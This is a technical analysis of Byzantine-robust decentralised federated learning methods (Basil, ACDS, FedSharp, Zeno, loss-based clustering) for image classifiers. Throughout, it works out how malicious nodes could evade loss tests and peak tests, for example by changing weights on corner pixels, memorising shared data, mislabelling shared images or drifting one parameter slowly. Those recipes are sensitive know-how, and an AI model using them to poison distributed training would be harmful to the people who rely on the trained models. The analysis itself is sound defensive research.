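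Now suppose that node 2 also has only images of class 1. It measures a loss of 0.223 for node 5's model and about 0.010 for the models of nodes 6 and 1, so it too continues from the malicious model. Node 4 then chooses among the models of nodes 1, 2 and 3. The first two descend from the malicious model, and node 3 is Byzantine. Node 4 has balanced data, so it can measure that all three are bad, but it must still pick one. Node 5 has the same problem when it chooses among the models of nodes 2, 3 and 4. After one trip round the ring, no honest node holds a model that descends from the earlier honest ones.

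This happens even though the ring follows Basil's safest setting, where S is one more than the number of Byzantine nodes. That setting guarantees that every candidate set includes an honest sender, but the honest sender's model may still be bad. To guarantee a good model, S would have to exceed the number of Byzantine nodes plus the number of honest nodes that the attack can fool, and nobody knows the second number in advance.

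With 33 Byzantine nodes, the earlier failure bound for the 100-node ring with S = 10 was about 5.3 in 10,000. If 17 honest nodes, scattered at random round the ring, also pass on the malicious model, there are 50 bad senders and the bound rises to about 6 in 100.

The harm can spread through similar neighbours, but an attacker could also send a different model to each receiver. If node 1 has only class 1 and node 2 only class 2, node 6 can send each of them a model that always favours that node's class. Both nodes select the harmful models, and node 4 again has no good candidate. The receivers could detect this with little extra communication by exchanging short digital fingerprints of the models they received, but Basil doesn't include this check.

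Researchers have already computed such individual models against other rules. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) describes selfish participants who want the others' models to fall behind their own. For each victim, they compute a target, which is the model they want the victim to have after it combines what it receives. The target balances closeness to the victim's model before combining, which keeps the victim useful as a source of training, against distance from the model the victim would have reached without the attack. The selfish participants then calculate what to send so that the victim's aggregation rule produces the target. The calculation would be different against lowest-loss selection, and simpler in one respect, because the victim copies the winning model whole.

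### Basil with one class per node

Elkordy and colleagues tested Basil on an extreme case of non-IID data. They sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by class and cut the sorted list into 100 parts, so each node had 500 images of a single class and each class went to ten nodes. As before, 33 nodes were Byzantine and S was 10.

Even without an attack, Basil's accuracy was low. The researchers then tried two attacks. In one, Byzantine nodes replaced all their parameters with random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the other, they reversed the signs of the parameters in randomly chosen layers. Basil failed completely under both, as did UBAR, the earlier decentralised method. On IID data, Basil had withstood the same attacks.

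According to Elkordy and colleagues, a node with only one class can't distinguish a high loss caused by a Byzantine model from one caused by an honest model trained on other classes. That accounts for nodes rejecting good models. The two-class example suggests why they might also accept bad ones. A network with random parameters may give one class a very high score on almost any image. If that class is the node's own, the random model has a loss near zero and beats every honest candidate. If every random model behaved this way, each would favor a given node's class about one time in ten. With 3.3 Byzantine candidates on average, a node would receive at least one such model in more than a quarter of its turns. The published results do not show how often this happened, so this explanation for accepting bad models remains a guess.

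To repair Basil for non-IID data, the researchers added Anonymous Cyclic Data Sharing (ACDS), which runs once before training:

1. The nodes split into groups, and each group forms a ring. Each node sets aside the data it considers sensitive and picks a random sample from the rest, which it divides into small batches.
2. The first node passes one batch to the second. The second keeps a copy, adds a batch of its own, shuffles the examples together and passes them on, and so on round the ring.
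3. On each later lap, a node removes its own old batch from the collection, keeps a copy of what is left, adds its next batch, shuffles and passes the collection on.
4. A last lap with dummy data delivers the batches that some nodes still lack.
5. The first node of each group sends the group's collection to all the nodes in the other groups.

The shuffling hides which node contributed each example, as long as nodes don't collude. In the researchers' scenario, 100 nodes are split into four groups, and each node shares 25 of its 500 images. This takes 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second. The busiest node transfers 75 megabits, which adds about 4% to the communication needed for training.

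With this 5% of the data shared, Basil withstood both attacks and reached about 50% test accuracy after 500 rounds. Plain ring training failed under both attacks, with or without sharing, so testing candidates clearly helps once nodes have a mix of classes. Sharing only 0.5% still gave reasonable results under the random-number attack.

A further experiment tested Basil when nodes refuse to share some of their data. It used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups such as fish, and gave each of 100 nodes images from one group. The 20 Byzantine nodes sent random numbers, and S was 5. Basil did about as well when nodes shared images from only two of the five classes in their group as when they shared images from all five.

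These results show that sharing protects Basil from crude failures. Elkordy and colleagues present ACDS as protection against "software/hardware faults", and say that the random numbers and reversed signs represent such faults. They did not test the hidden attack on non-IID data, or any model fitted to a victim's data.

Sinha and colleagues did add the hidden attack when they retested Basil with ACDS over noisy links. Sharing helped at first, but the gain faded as noise built up in the models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Basil ended at 35.0% accuracy without sharing and 35.1% with it when attackers sent random vectors. Their data were also much less skewed than one class per node. They split the data using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, a common choice that gives most nodes several classes in uneven amounts. If each node's class shares follow that distribution, a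 model that always outputs those shares has an average loss of about 1.67. Such a model could compete with honest models early in training, but good honest models would beat it at most nodes.

### What the shared data give an attacker

Byzantine nodes take part in the sharing, so they also receive the shared images. If 100 nodes each share 25 of their 500 images, the shared collection has 2,500 images. An honest node holds its own 500 and 2,475 from others, a pool of 2,975. The attackers know 2,500 of these, or 84%, and the other 475 are private to the node.

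How much this matters depends on whether the validation batch is drawn from the whole pool, including shared images. Elkordy and colleagues define the batch as a random sample from the node's local dataset but don't say explicitly that shared images join that dataset. The shared images very likely do. Basil trains and tests on the same batch, so any shared image a node trains on must also appear in its tests. It would also be hard to explain why sharing made Basil work if nodes still tested candidates on only one class.

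If so, sharing makes one attack much harder and another much easier. The table compares three levels of sharing when each node starts with one class.

| Images each node shares | Node's own class in its pool | Lowest loss for a model that ignores the image | Pool known to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5% (2.5 on average) | 70% | 1.27 | 33% |
| 5% (25) | 24% | 2.22 | 84% |

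At 5%, a model that gives the same answer for every image has a loss barely below the 2.30 of uniform guessing, so the simple attack from the two-class example no longer works. At 0.5%, such a model could still beat honest models for part of the training.

But an attacker who knows 84% of the pool can try to memorise that part. Suppose an honest model has a loss of 1.00 on all of the node's images. A malicious model has a loss of 0.01 on the shared images it has memorised and guesses on the rest, where its loss is 2.30. Its average loss over the pool is 0.38, so the node would select it over the honest model. The node would still select it if its loss on the unseen images were 6, which is far worse than guessing.

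Sharing data also removes the main obstacle to spreading such a model. In the ring example, the harm stopped at node 1 because node 2 tested the model on different data. After ACDS, all honest nodes hold the same 2,500 shared images, so a model that has memorised them scores well at every node in the ring. The attacker no longer needs similar neighbours or a separate model for each receiver.

This attack is limited because honest models also train on the shared images. Over 500 rounds, the 67 honest nodes together draw each one about 900 times, so honest models will partly memorise them and the malicious model's advantage will shrink. The attack should therefore work best early, when honest training can still repair the damage. It is also uncertain whether Basil's small network can memorise 2,500 images and still misclassify similar ones.

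When each node holds only one class, a node can't protect itself by testing candidates only on its 475 private images, because a model that always outputs that node's class would again be selected. An attacker might also combine the two attacks with a model that memorises the shared images and outputs the victim's class for all others.

Attackers can also corrupt the shared data. The 33 Byzantine nodes contribute 825 of the 2,500 shared images. Those 825 images make up 28% of each honest node's pool, or about 22 images in a batch of 80. If they are labelled wrongly, every honest node trains on the errors, which does harm even if no node ever selects a Byzantine model. The wrong labels also distort model selection. Suppose an honest model has a loss of 1.00 on correctly labelled images and 3.00 on mislabelled ones, for an average of 1.55. A malicious model that fits the wrong labels perfectly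 can then have a loss of up to 2.1 on the correctly labelled images and still have the lower average.

ACDS does not check labels, and because sharing is anonymous, an honest node can't trace a bad image to its source. A Byzantine node could also alter other nodes' images before passing the collection on. The first node of each group has the most power, because it alone sends the group's 625 images to the other groups. If 33 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and the first nodes are chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the four is Byzantine is about 80%. Elkordy and colleagues warn of this kind of problem in an earlier method for anonymous sharing, where faulty computations could distort the shared data. Their experiments with ACDS do not include poisoned or altered data.

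### Copying an honest node

A Byzantine node can exploit differences in data without building a bad model. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, propose the mimic attack, in which all Byzantine participants send exact copies of one honest participant's updates. No filter can separate the copies from the original by their content. The attack counts that participant's data several times, which reduces the influence of everyone else's data.

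They tested it in training with a central server, with 25 participants of whom 5 were Byzantine. The server used one of several rules for combining updates:

| Rule | Accuracy, IID data | Accuracy, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum (picks the update closest to its neighbours) | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
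| Centered clipping (limits the size of deviations) | 93.2% | 91.5% |

On non-IID data, three of the four robust rules did much worse than plain averaging. The attack worsens a weakness these rules have even without attackers. For example, if about half of the participants hold the number +1 and the others −1, the true average is near 0, but a median has to return +1 or −1. In a separate test with no attackers and some classes much rarer than others, the same three rules reached at most 90% accuracy on non-IID data because the model learned only the two or three most common classes.

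Lowest-loss selection has the same underlying problem, since it also picks a single model where no single participant represents everyone. But the mimic attack relies on many copies of one participant's input, and extra copies have little effect in Basil. Five copies of one model have the same loss, so they have no better chance of being selected than the original. Copying could, however, carry a model further than it would normally travel. Each model goes only to the next S nodes, but a Byzantine node further along the ring could pass an old copy to a distant node with the same class of images. That node might prefer the copy to newer models trained on other classes, and the ring could gradually split into separate lines of models, one for each class. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

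Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies its usual rule to the averages, which resemble one another more than the original updates did. They acknowledge that this can multiply the fraction of Byzantine inputs by the group size, because one bad update corrupts the average of its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky grouping may not make the averages any more alike, so bucketing cannot guarantee an improvement in every round. Bucketing would work badly in Basil, where in the worst case a node has one honest candidate among 34. If the node averaged its candidates in pairs before testing them, every pair would contain a Byzantine model.

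## Harmful models that barely change the loss

A Byzantine node can also send a model that is almost identical to an honest one, as in the hidden attack, which changes one parameter of the honest average by a large amount. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced this attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) to defeat distance-based rules. Later work proposed countering it by testing the loss, but this works only if the changed parameter affects the loss on the receiving node's batch, and many parameters hardly affect it.

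### Room for one large change

The distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their parameters. Suppose each of an honest model's $d$ parameters typically differs from the honest average by $\delta$. The squared differences add up to $d\delta^2$, so the model is $\delta\sqrt{d}$ from the average. If the honest models deviate independently, any two of them are $\sqrt{2}\,\delta\sqrt{d}$ apart.

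An attacker who sends the average with one parameter shifted by $\gamma$ is at a distance of about

$$\sqrt{d\,\delta^2 + \gamma^2}$$

from each honest model. This is no more than the distance between two honest models as long as $\gamma$ is at most $\delta\sqrt{d}$. The larger the model, the larger the change an attacker can hide in one parameter.

Basil's CIFAR-10 network has 117,706 parameters. If honest parameters typically deviate by 0.01, the attacker can shift one parameter by 0.01 × √117,706 ≈ 3.4 and still be as close to the honest models as they are to each other. By comparison, no weight in the network's largest layer is bigger than about 0.05 at the start of training. A smaller shift, such as 1.7, puts the malicious model closer to the honest models than they are to each other, so a rule that picks the most central model would prefer it.

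El Mhamdi and colleagues studied training in which participants send gradients to a central server. The attackers can push the same parameter in the same direction at every step, so the error grows. In experiments on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack did serious damage under Krum and two other distance-based rules. These rules had proofs of convergence, but such proofs show only that training settles somewhere, which for a neural network can be a useless model.

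Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on individual parameters. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes Bulyan as applying Krum repeatedly to select a subset of the updates, then trimming the extreme values of each parameter and averaging the rest. Trimming can easily remove an enormous value in one parameter, even when the update's total distance from the others is small.

### Why nodes began to test the loss

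Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) concluded from attacks of this kind, in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, that a node should measure performance directly, because two gradients can be close together and still perform very differently. Their method, UBAR, tests the loss of the models that pass a distance check. Basil drops the distance check, and Elkordy and colleagues credit the loss test for Basil's robustness to the hidden attack.

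This reasoning clearly holds for some parameters. Each output class has a bias, a parameter added to that class's score for every image. Raising one bias by 3.4 multiplies the odds of that class against each other class by about 30. On balanced data, this would raise the loss sharply, and the node would reject the model.

Other parameters can change enormously without affecting the loss. Basil's MNIST network has a weight from each of the image's 784 pixels to each of the 100 units in the next layer. The digits sit in the middle of the image, so the corner pixels are always dark. If dark pixels enter the network as zeros, the weights from a corner pixel are always multiplied by zero. An attacker can then set such a weight to 3.4 or 3,400 without changing the output for any digit.

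Most units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit is active on only 1% of images, changing one of its outgoing weights affects the model's output only on those images. A batch of 80 has a 45% chance of containing none of them, in which case its loss doesn't change at all.

For a parameter that does affect ordinary images, the size of the effect depends on the slope and the curvature of the loss. If $g_p$ is the slope with respect to parameter $p$ and $h_p$ the curvature, a shift of $\gamma$ changes the loss by about

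$$g_p\,\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_p\,\gamma^2$$

Late in training, most slopes are small, so the curvature term matters more. An attacker who can see the honest models and has some similar data can try many parameters and choose one with very low curvature.

A change that doesn't affect ordinary images can still do harm on rare images, on other nodes' data or on inputs the attacker has marked, as in a backdoor. El Mhamdi and colleagues left open how much an error in one parameter affects a neural network, and the answer probably varies greatly from one parameter to another.

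### Basil's test against the hidden attack

Elkordy and colleagues tested Basil against the hidden attack on IID CIFAR-10 data, with the usual 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, and ten candidates per node. The attackers waited 20 rounds before starting because the attack relies on honest models being similar, and these models become more similar as training proceeds.

Basil withstood the attack. The worst accuracy among its honest nodes stayed well above UBAR's, while plain ring training, which tests nothing, did badly. Results on MNIST supported the same conclusions. In further runs, Basil also withstood the hidden attack with different numbers of Byzantine nodes.

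These results are good evidence that Basil resists the original hidden attack, but that attack was designed to keep the distance small and does nothing to keep the loss small. Elkordy and colleagues do not report which parameter the attackers changed or by how much, or describe any search for a parameter that the loss test would miss. The choice of parameter matters because an attack that would succeed on a corner-pixel weight would fail on an output bias.

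The accuracy figures also have two possible explanations. The nodes may have rejected the attackers' models because the changed parameter raised the loss. Or they may often have selected those models with little harm, since each was the average of the honest models with only one parameter changed, and that average is a good model. Averaging can even lower the loss by smoothing out the randomness of individual gradient steps. Deciding between these explanations would require a count of how often nodes selected a Byzantine model.

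### How channel noise helps the attacker

In the noisy-link experiments mentioned earlier, where Basil often selected the hidden attackers' models, Sinha and colleagues drew the error in each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This represents the error left after a receiver corrects an analogue radio signal. Ordinary digital links with error correction deliver the numbers unchanged, so they avoid this problem.

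The errors accumulate because each node trains a model that already contains noise from earlier links. Near the best value of a parameter, one gradient step moves it a fraction $\eta h$ of the way back, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ the curvature of the loss. This reduces the variance of the inherited noise by a fraction of about $2\eta h$. Receiving the next model adds a variance of $\sigma^2$, or $\sigma^2/q$ if the node averages $q$ models with independent errors. The variance stops growing when each hop removes as much as it adds, which happens at

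$$v^* \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta h}$$

Noisier links raise this level, and averaging more models lowers it. A higher learning rate or sharper curvature also lowers it, because training then removes old noise faster. The factor $1/(2\eta h)$ is roughly the number of hops whose noise a model still carries.

Learning rates usually fall during training, so the noise level rises. The table applies the formula to the experiments, where $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the learning rate in round $k$ is $0.03/(1+0.03k)$. It uses $h = 1$, the constant in Sinha and colleagues' design. They did not measure $h$, so the table shows the trend but not the true noise in each parameter.

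| Round | Learning rate | Hops of noise retained | Noise per parameter, one model kept | Noise per parameter, 33 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0188 | 27 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 67 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 0.0019 | 267 | 0.163 | 0.028 |

By round 500, the noise in a single model would be three times as large as the biggest starting weights in the CIFAR-10 network's largest layer.

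Averaging the honest models cancels part of this noise, which is why Basil tends to prefer a hidden attacker's model to an honest one.

Averaging removes less noise when the honest models share more of it. If each honest node continues from the previous node's model, neighbouring models inherit mostly the same errors, which averaging cannot cancel. If the 67 honest models form one such chain with $h = 1$, their average has about 31% less noise variance than a single model at round 20 and 4% less at round 500. In both cases, the reduction equals the noise variance of roughly ten hops. In a real ring, where nodes sometimes continue from older models, the honest models would share less noise and the reduction would be larger.

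Even ten hops' worth of noise gives the attacker considerable room. By the curvature formula, removing a variance of $10\sigma^2$ from every parameter lowers the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\sigma^2 \cdot d\,\bar{h}$, where $\bar{h}$ is the average curvature. Shifting one parameter of average curvature by $\gamma$ raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{h}\gamma^2$. The two balance when

$$\gamma = \sigma\sqrt{10\,d}$$

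which is about 11 for the CIFAR-10 network. The formula isn't accurate for a shift that large. But the attacker gains a little on each of 117,706 parameters and pays for a change in only one, so the malicious model can easily have the lowest loss.

### Basil collapses without attackers too

Sinha and colleagues compared Basil with their own method, FedSharp, on a ring of 100 nodes with 33 attackers. The attackers sent either random vectors or, from round 21, hidden-attack models. Across both attacks and both IID and non-IID data, FedSharp reached 93.5–94.9% accuracy on MNIST, while Basil reached 29.4–38.1%. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached 32.8–48.8% and Basil 10.0–30.5%.

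Most of Basil's low accuracy comes from the noise rather than the attackers. When the attackers sent random vectors, Basil rejected every malicious model, but its accuracy still deteriorated. It deteriorated in a similar way with no Byzantine nodes, falling to 10% on CIFAR-10, the level of guessing among ten classes.

Basil's better result on CIFAR-10 under the hidden attack suggests that the attackers' less noisy models helped more than the changed parameter hurt, though Basil's accuracy soon stopped improving. The attackers fooled the rule into selecting their models, but the experiment shows no net harm compared with a noisy ring of honest nodes.

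The hidden attack's effect on Basil is visible only in the runs without channel noise, which Sinha and colleagues used as a reference. On MNIST, FedSharp with noise came within 1.3 percentage points of noise-free Basil when attackers sent random vectors, and overtook it under the hidden attack. FedSharp's accuracy on IID data was nearly the same under both attacks (94.8% and 94.9%), which suggests that noise-free Basil did slightly worse under the hidden attack. Sinha and colleagues explain a similar result on CIFAR-10 in the same way. They think Basil inherits malicious changes that FedSharp removes.

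The hidden attack may lower Basil's accuracy on MNIST without noise by about a percentage point, which is a small effect to infer from single runs. Sinha and colleagues likewise say that a single run cannot establish a difference as small as the one between FedSharp (33.0%) and Basil with data sharing (31.6%) on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. The gap of more than 50 points on MNIST is far too large to be due to chance.

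FedSharp also had more resources in the comparison. Its nodes chose from 66 stored models and took five gradient steps per turn, while Basil's chose from ten and took one. Over 500 rounds, the 67 honest nodes took 167,500 steps with FedSharp and 33,500 with Basil. Five steps remove about five times as much inherited noise per hop as one, so in the simple model above they lower the noise level about fivefold, on top of the 33-fold reduction from averaging. Sinha and colleagues do not test Basil with five steps, or FedSharp with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

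### How FedSharp screens, ranks and averages

FedSharp keeps Basil's ring and its loss test but puts a check on the parameters before the test and averages the models that pass. With $b$ Byzantine nodes in the ring, a node does the following on its turn:

1. It takes the latest models from the $2b$ nodes before it, which is 66 models when $b$ is 33. At least 33 of them come from honest nodes.
2. For each parameter, it computes the median of the 66 values. Together these medians form a reference model.
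3. It subtracts the reference from each received model and applies the peak test, which rejects a model if one parameter deviates far more than the rest.
4. It measures the loss of the remaining models on a mini-batch and keeps the 33 with the lowest loss.
5. It averages those 33 models.
6. It trains the average for five steps. Two extra terms in the loss make the model less sensitive to small errors in its parameters and keep it close to the average. The first step reuses the validation batch and each later step draws a new one.

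The peak test calculates a ratio for each model. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of the model's deviations from the reference, then

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{d}\;\max_p |v_p|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|_2}$$

where $\|\mathbf{v}\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. The ratio compares the largest deviation with the typical one. If all parameters deviate equally, $R$ is 1. If only one parameter deviates, $R$ is $\sqrt{d}$, or 343 for the CIFAR-10 network. For pure channel noise, it is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, or 4.8. The node rejects a model when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times this last value, which gives a threshold of 12.08 for CIFAR-10 and 11.94 for MNIST.

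The earlier example of a hidden attack, a shift of 3.4 with noise of 0.01 on every parameter, has a ratio of about 243, twenty times the threshold. An honest model whose deviations are pure noise has less than a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of failing the test. That calculation leaves out the differences that training causes between honest models, but Sinha and colleagues report that the test kept the honest models in their experiments.

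Without the peak test, ranking by loss could increase the attackers' share of the result. An average set of 66 candidates contains 22 Byzantine ones. If all 22 sent the low-noise average with one changed parameter, they could take 22 of the 33 places and make up two thirds of the result. With the peak test, the attackers' share was about 2%. The loss ranking filters out random vectors, which pass the peak test because their deviations are spread over all parameters.

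FedSharp's guarantee is weaker than it looks when the attackers are in the worst possible positions. If all 33 Byzantine nodes are among the 66 nodes before an honest node, half of that node's candidate models are malicious. The median of an even number of values lies between the middle two, one of which can then be an attacker's, so the attackers can move the reference. Sinha and colleagues note that storing one more model would give honest nodes a strict majority. As with Basil, this placement is a realistic concern only if the attacker can choose which nodes to compromise.

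### Changes that pass the peak test

The peak test detects a change only if it is concentrated in a few parameters. Suppose an attacker changes $k$ parameters by the same amount $a$ and leaves the rest at the reference values. The largest deviation is $a$ and the length of the whole change is $a\sqrt{k}$, so

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

The amount $a$ cancels out, so a model passes when $k$ is at least $d$ divided by the square of the threshold. For the CIFAR-10 network this is 117,706 / 145.9, or about 807 parameters, less than 1% of the total. A change of any size passes the peak test if it is spread evenly over at least that many parameters.

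Channel noise also gives the attacker some room below 807, because the test compares the largest deviation with the typical one, and noise raises the typical one. With noise of 0.01, the approximate limits are as follows.

| Parameters changed | Largest change to each that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.17 |
| 600 | 0.24 |
| 800 | 1.3 |
| 807 or more | no limit |

A model that passes still has to rank well on loss, and many changes of this size would prevent that. For example, the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 193 parameters for each output class. Raising all 965 parameters of five classes by a large amount gives a ratio of 11.0, which passes, but the model would then almost never choose any of the other five classes. A node with balanced data would reject it because half of its batch would have a very high loss, while a node that has only the favoured classes might accept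 it.

On MNIST, an attacker can pass both tests with IID data. The ratio threshold of 11.94 requires a change spread over at least 629 of the network's 89,610 parameters. Seven corner pixels have 700 weights between them, and changing all 700 by the same amount gives a ratio of 11.3, just under the threshold. These pixels are always dark in ordinary digits, so if dark pixels enter the network as zeros, the change doesn't affect the loss on those digits. Honest training doesn't repair the weights either, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, which is always zero. The attacker would control how the network responds to images in which those pixels are lit.

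An attacker could also change a single parameter slowly. A shift of 0.1 has a ratio of about 10 when the noise is 0.01, so it normally passes. If 22 attackers all send the honest average with this shift and all are among the final 33, the average moves by 0.067. The next honest models start from the shifted value, so the reference moves too, and the attackers can add another 0.1 to it. The drift can stop if honest training pulls the parameter back as fast as the attackers push it, or if the shift raises the loss enough for the ranking to exclude their models. Neither would happen with a weight from a corner pixel, because it has no effect on the loss of ordinary digits.

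Attacks that make small changes to many parameters have beaten other defences. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack by a few corrupted participants, who estimate the average and spread of each parameter, then shift every parameter by a small amount. Krum selected the malicious update because no parameter was far from the average. The attack also defeated Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues had designed against one large change. *SpectralKrum* notes the same weakness in rules that treat parameters separately, and adds that non-IID data make it worse because honest values already vary almost as much as the rule allows.

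Neither of those papers tests FedSharp. A change that is spread over many parameters and does real harm may raise the loss enough for the ranking to reject it. Sinha and colleagues did not test such a change chosen to keep the loss low. They tested only random vectors, which the loss ranking is meant to reject, and one large change, which the peak test is meant to reject.

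## Attacks designed to pass a server's validation test

Several research groups have designed attacks to pass a validation test, nearly always one in which a central server uses its own data to check what participants send. This test resembles the one a Basil node runs, but four differences affect how far the results apply to Basil.

| | Server | Basil node | For an attacker, Basil is |
|---|---|---|---|
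| What it tests | Usually updates, meaning proposed changes to a model the server already has | Whole models | Easier, because a node can't keep its own previous model instead |
| Validation data | Drawn from data that should represent all participants | A batch of the node's own data | Easier, especially with non-IID data |
| What gets through | Every update that is good enough, or the best several | Only the model with the lowest loss | Harder |
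| What happens next | The server averages the accepted updates | The node copies the model whole | Easier |

In both settings, the test measures loss only on the data at hand, so it misses harm that doesn't raise this loss.

### How Zeno scores an update

Zeno, the server method whose batch sizes came up earlier, gives an update $u$ to the current model $x$ the score

$$f_r(x) - f_r(x-\gamma u) - \rho\,\|u\|^2$$

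where $f_r$ is the average loss on the server's batch, $\gamma$ the learning rate, $\|u\|$ the length of the update and $\rho$ a constant. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the loss, and the third is a penalty for size. With $m$ workers, the server discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It must set $b$ to at least $q$, the number of faulty workers.

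Suppose two updates both lower the loss by 0.02, but one has length 2 and the other length 10. With the $\rho$ of 0.0005 that Xie and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.002 and 0.05, so the short update scores 0.018 and the long one −0.03. The penalty helps because a short faulty update does less damage and is easier for honest updates to cancel. But a large $\rho$ makes the score less sensitive to the loss, which could let harmful updates through. Basil has no such penalty.

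The convergence proof needs these conditions:

- The loss on the server's batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss that training is meant to minimise.
- The server draws the batch after the updates arrive.
- Honest gradients are correct on average, and both their variance and their average squared length have upper limits.
- The loss is smooth, and $\rho$ is large enough for how sharply the loss can curve downwards.
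- At least one worker is honest.

Faulty workers may send anything. The experiments probably didn't meet the condition on $\rho$. With their learning rate of 0.1, a $\rho$ of 0.0005 covers only losses whose downward curvature stays below 0.1, and nobody can guarantee that for a neural network. Xie and colleagues justify a small $\rho$ in practice by assuming the loss is convex near the current model.

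The proof's central step compares updates by rank. The third-best update overall must score at least as high as the third-best honest update, and the same holds for every other rank. Each update the server keeps can therefore be paired with an honest one that scores no higher. Xie and colleagues conclude that any faulty updates among those kept are harmless, but the comparison shows only that they scored well on the server's batch, which a backdoored update could also do. The earlier objection also still applies, because the batch itself determines which updates the server keeps.

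For $T$ rounds, the result is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(x^t)\|^2 \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}\right)$$

where $F$ is the expected loss. The left side is small when training has nearly levelled off. The last term doesn't shrink however long training runs, and it depends heavily on how many updates the server keeps. With 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, the fraction is 0.125 if the server keeps eight updates and 64 if it keeps only one. The case closest to Basil therefore has the weakest guarantee, although a weak bound doesn't prove that performance will be poor.

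Xie and colleagues did not test an attacker who used the score to design an update. In a non-IID test with wrong labels, Zeno made reasonable progress while the other rules did much worse. But the server in that test held the entire dataset, which no node in a decentralised network does.

### A bound for lowest-loss selection

A more recent server method tests whole models, as Basil does. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server measures the loss of every participant's model on trusted data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. The server doesn't need to know how many participants are malicious.

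The paper's outline of a proof considers a server that keeps only the lowest-loss model, which is lowest-loss selection. Let $f$ be the expected loss and $f_S$ the loss on the server's data, and suppose the two differ by at most $\delta$ for every possible model. If the server chooses $\hat{x}$ and $h$ is any honest candidate, then

$$f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; f_S(\hat{x})+\delta \;\le\; f_S(h)+\delta \;\le\; f(h)+2\delta$$

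The middle step holds because $\hat{x}$ has the lowest measured loss. The chosen model is therefore at most $2\delta$ worse than the best honest one, whatever the attacker sends, so the bound also holds for adaptive attacks.

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small. A model that has memorised the validation data might have a loss of 0.01 on that data and 2.30 elsewhere, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 2.29, which is too large. At a Basil node, $\delta$ must also cover the sampling noise of a small batch and any difference between the node's data and everyone else's. The earlier model that always outputs class 1 also makes $\delta$ too large at a node that has only class 1 data.

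Kritharakis and colleagues say that under suitable assumptions $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of trusted examples. This is too optimistic in general, because even for one fixed model the sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{M}$. If a model's loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, the typical error with 5,000 examples is 0.014. The bound also allows a setback of $2\delta$ in every round, which training has to make up.

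In the experiments, five of the ten participants were malicious and began attacking in round 15 of 50. The data were IID. For CIFAR-10, the server had about 5,000 images for testing models, over 60 times as many as a batch of 80. The table shows average accuracy after the attacks began, over three runs. Multi-Krum averages the updates that lie closest to their neighbours, and the researchers gave it the number of malicious participants.

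| Dataset and attack | Loss-based clustering | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 67.0% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 64.9% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed signs | 65.5% | 1.9% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 64.9% | 12.2% | 65.4% |
| MNIST, no attack | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, wrong labels | 98.4% | 36.7% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, reversed signs | 98.4% | 9.8% | 98.3% |
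| MNIST, random noise | 98.3% | 11.7% | 98.3% |

The loss test clearly helped against wrong labels on MNIST, where the malicious models resembled one another and misled Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, the loss test and Multi-Krum were within half a percentage point of each other under every attack.

None of these attacks was adaptive. Each malicious participant acted alone and did not try to keep its loss low. An adaptive attacker might exploit the clustering. Suppose five honest models have a loss of 0.5, four malicious ones have a loss of 1.5 and a fifth malicious one has a loss of 100. The high-loss group then contains only the model with a loss of 100, and the server averages the other four malicious models with the five honest ones. Lowest-loss selection would still pick an honest model.

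### A loss test that misses a group of attackers

The best-documented failure of a loss-based rule comes from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019). The attack aims to do general damage to the shared model. In each round, the attackers estimate which way honest training would move it and send models that push it the opposite way, within the limits of the server's aggregation rule. The errors build up over many rounds.

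As a possible defence, they proposed loss-based rejection, which checks what happens when the server leaves a model out:

1. The server combines all the models it has received, using its usual aggregation rule, and measures the loss of the result on a validation set.
2. It leaves out one participant's model, combines the others and measures the loss again.
3. It subtracts the second loss from the first. A large difference means that including the model does harm.
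4. After doing this for every participant, it discards the $c$ models with the largest differences and combines the rest. Here $c$ is an upper limit on the number of attackers.

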